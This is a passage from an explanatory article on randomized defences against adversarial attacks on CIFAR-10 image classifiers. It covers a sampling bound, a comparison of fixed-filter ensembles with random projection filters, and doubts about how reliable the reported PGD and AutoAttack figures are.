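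A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a limit of 8/255 gives the attacker up to 17 choices for each, so A can reach 17^3072. With η = 0.2 and δ = 0.01, the formula then requires about 22 million settings. A tighter standard inequality reduces this to about 109,000, still far too many to run on every image. A finite mixture doesn't need this sampling because the defender can compute the weighted vote directly, but doing so loses the computational saving that made mixtures attractive.

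Ahmadi and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with a defence by Dong and Xu that uses random projection filters. The original defence gives random values to three quarters of the filters in the first layer of a ResNet-18 and redraws them for each input. Ahmadi and colleagues instead trained 11 networks, each with its own fixed random filters, and compared their vote with a majority vote over 30 fresh draws from the original defence.

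| Attack | Vote of 11 fixed networks (%) | Vote over 30 fresh draws (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.03 | 85.80 |
| PGD | 63.02 | 62.49 |
| Fast Gradient Sign Method | 66.00 | 64.52 |
| AutoAttack | 66.96 | 65.91 |

The fixed networks did slightly better in every row, so removing the randomness did not reduce measured robustness. But the theorem uses many settings of one trained classifier, while each network in this test was trained with its own filters, which may explain the improvement.

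The absolute figures are also somewhat suspect. AutoAttack is normally stronger than PGD, yet both defences were more accurate against AutoAttack. This suggests the attacks were poorly suited to votes and random filters, much as adaptive PGD was to mixtures. A vote counts only final answers, so its output stays constant under most small changes to an image and has no useful gradient. The attacker has to follow the gradient of a smooth substitute, and a poor substitute can make even a deterministic defence look more robust than it is.
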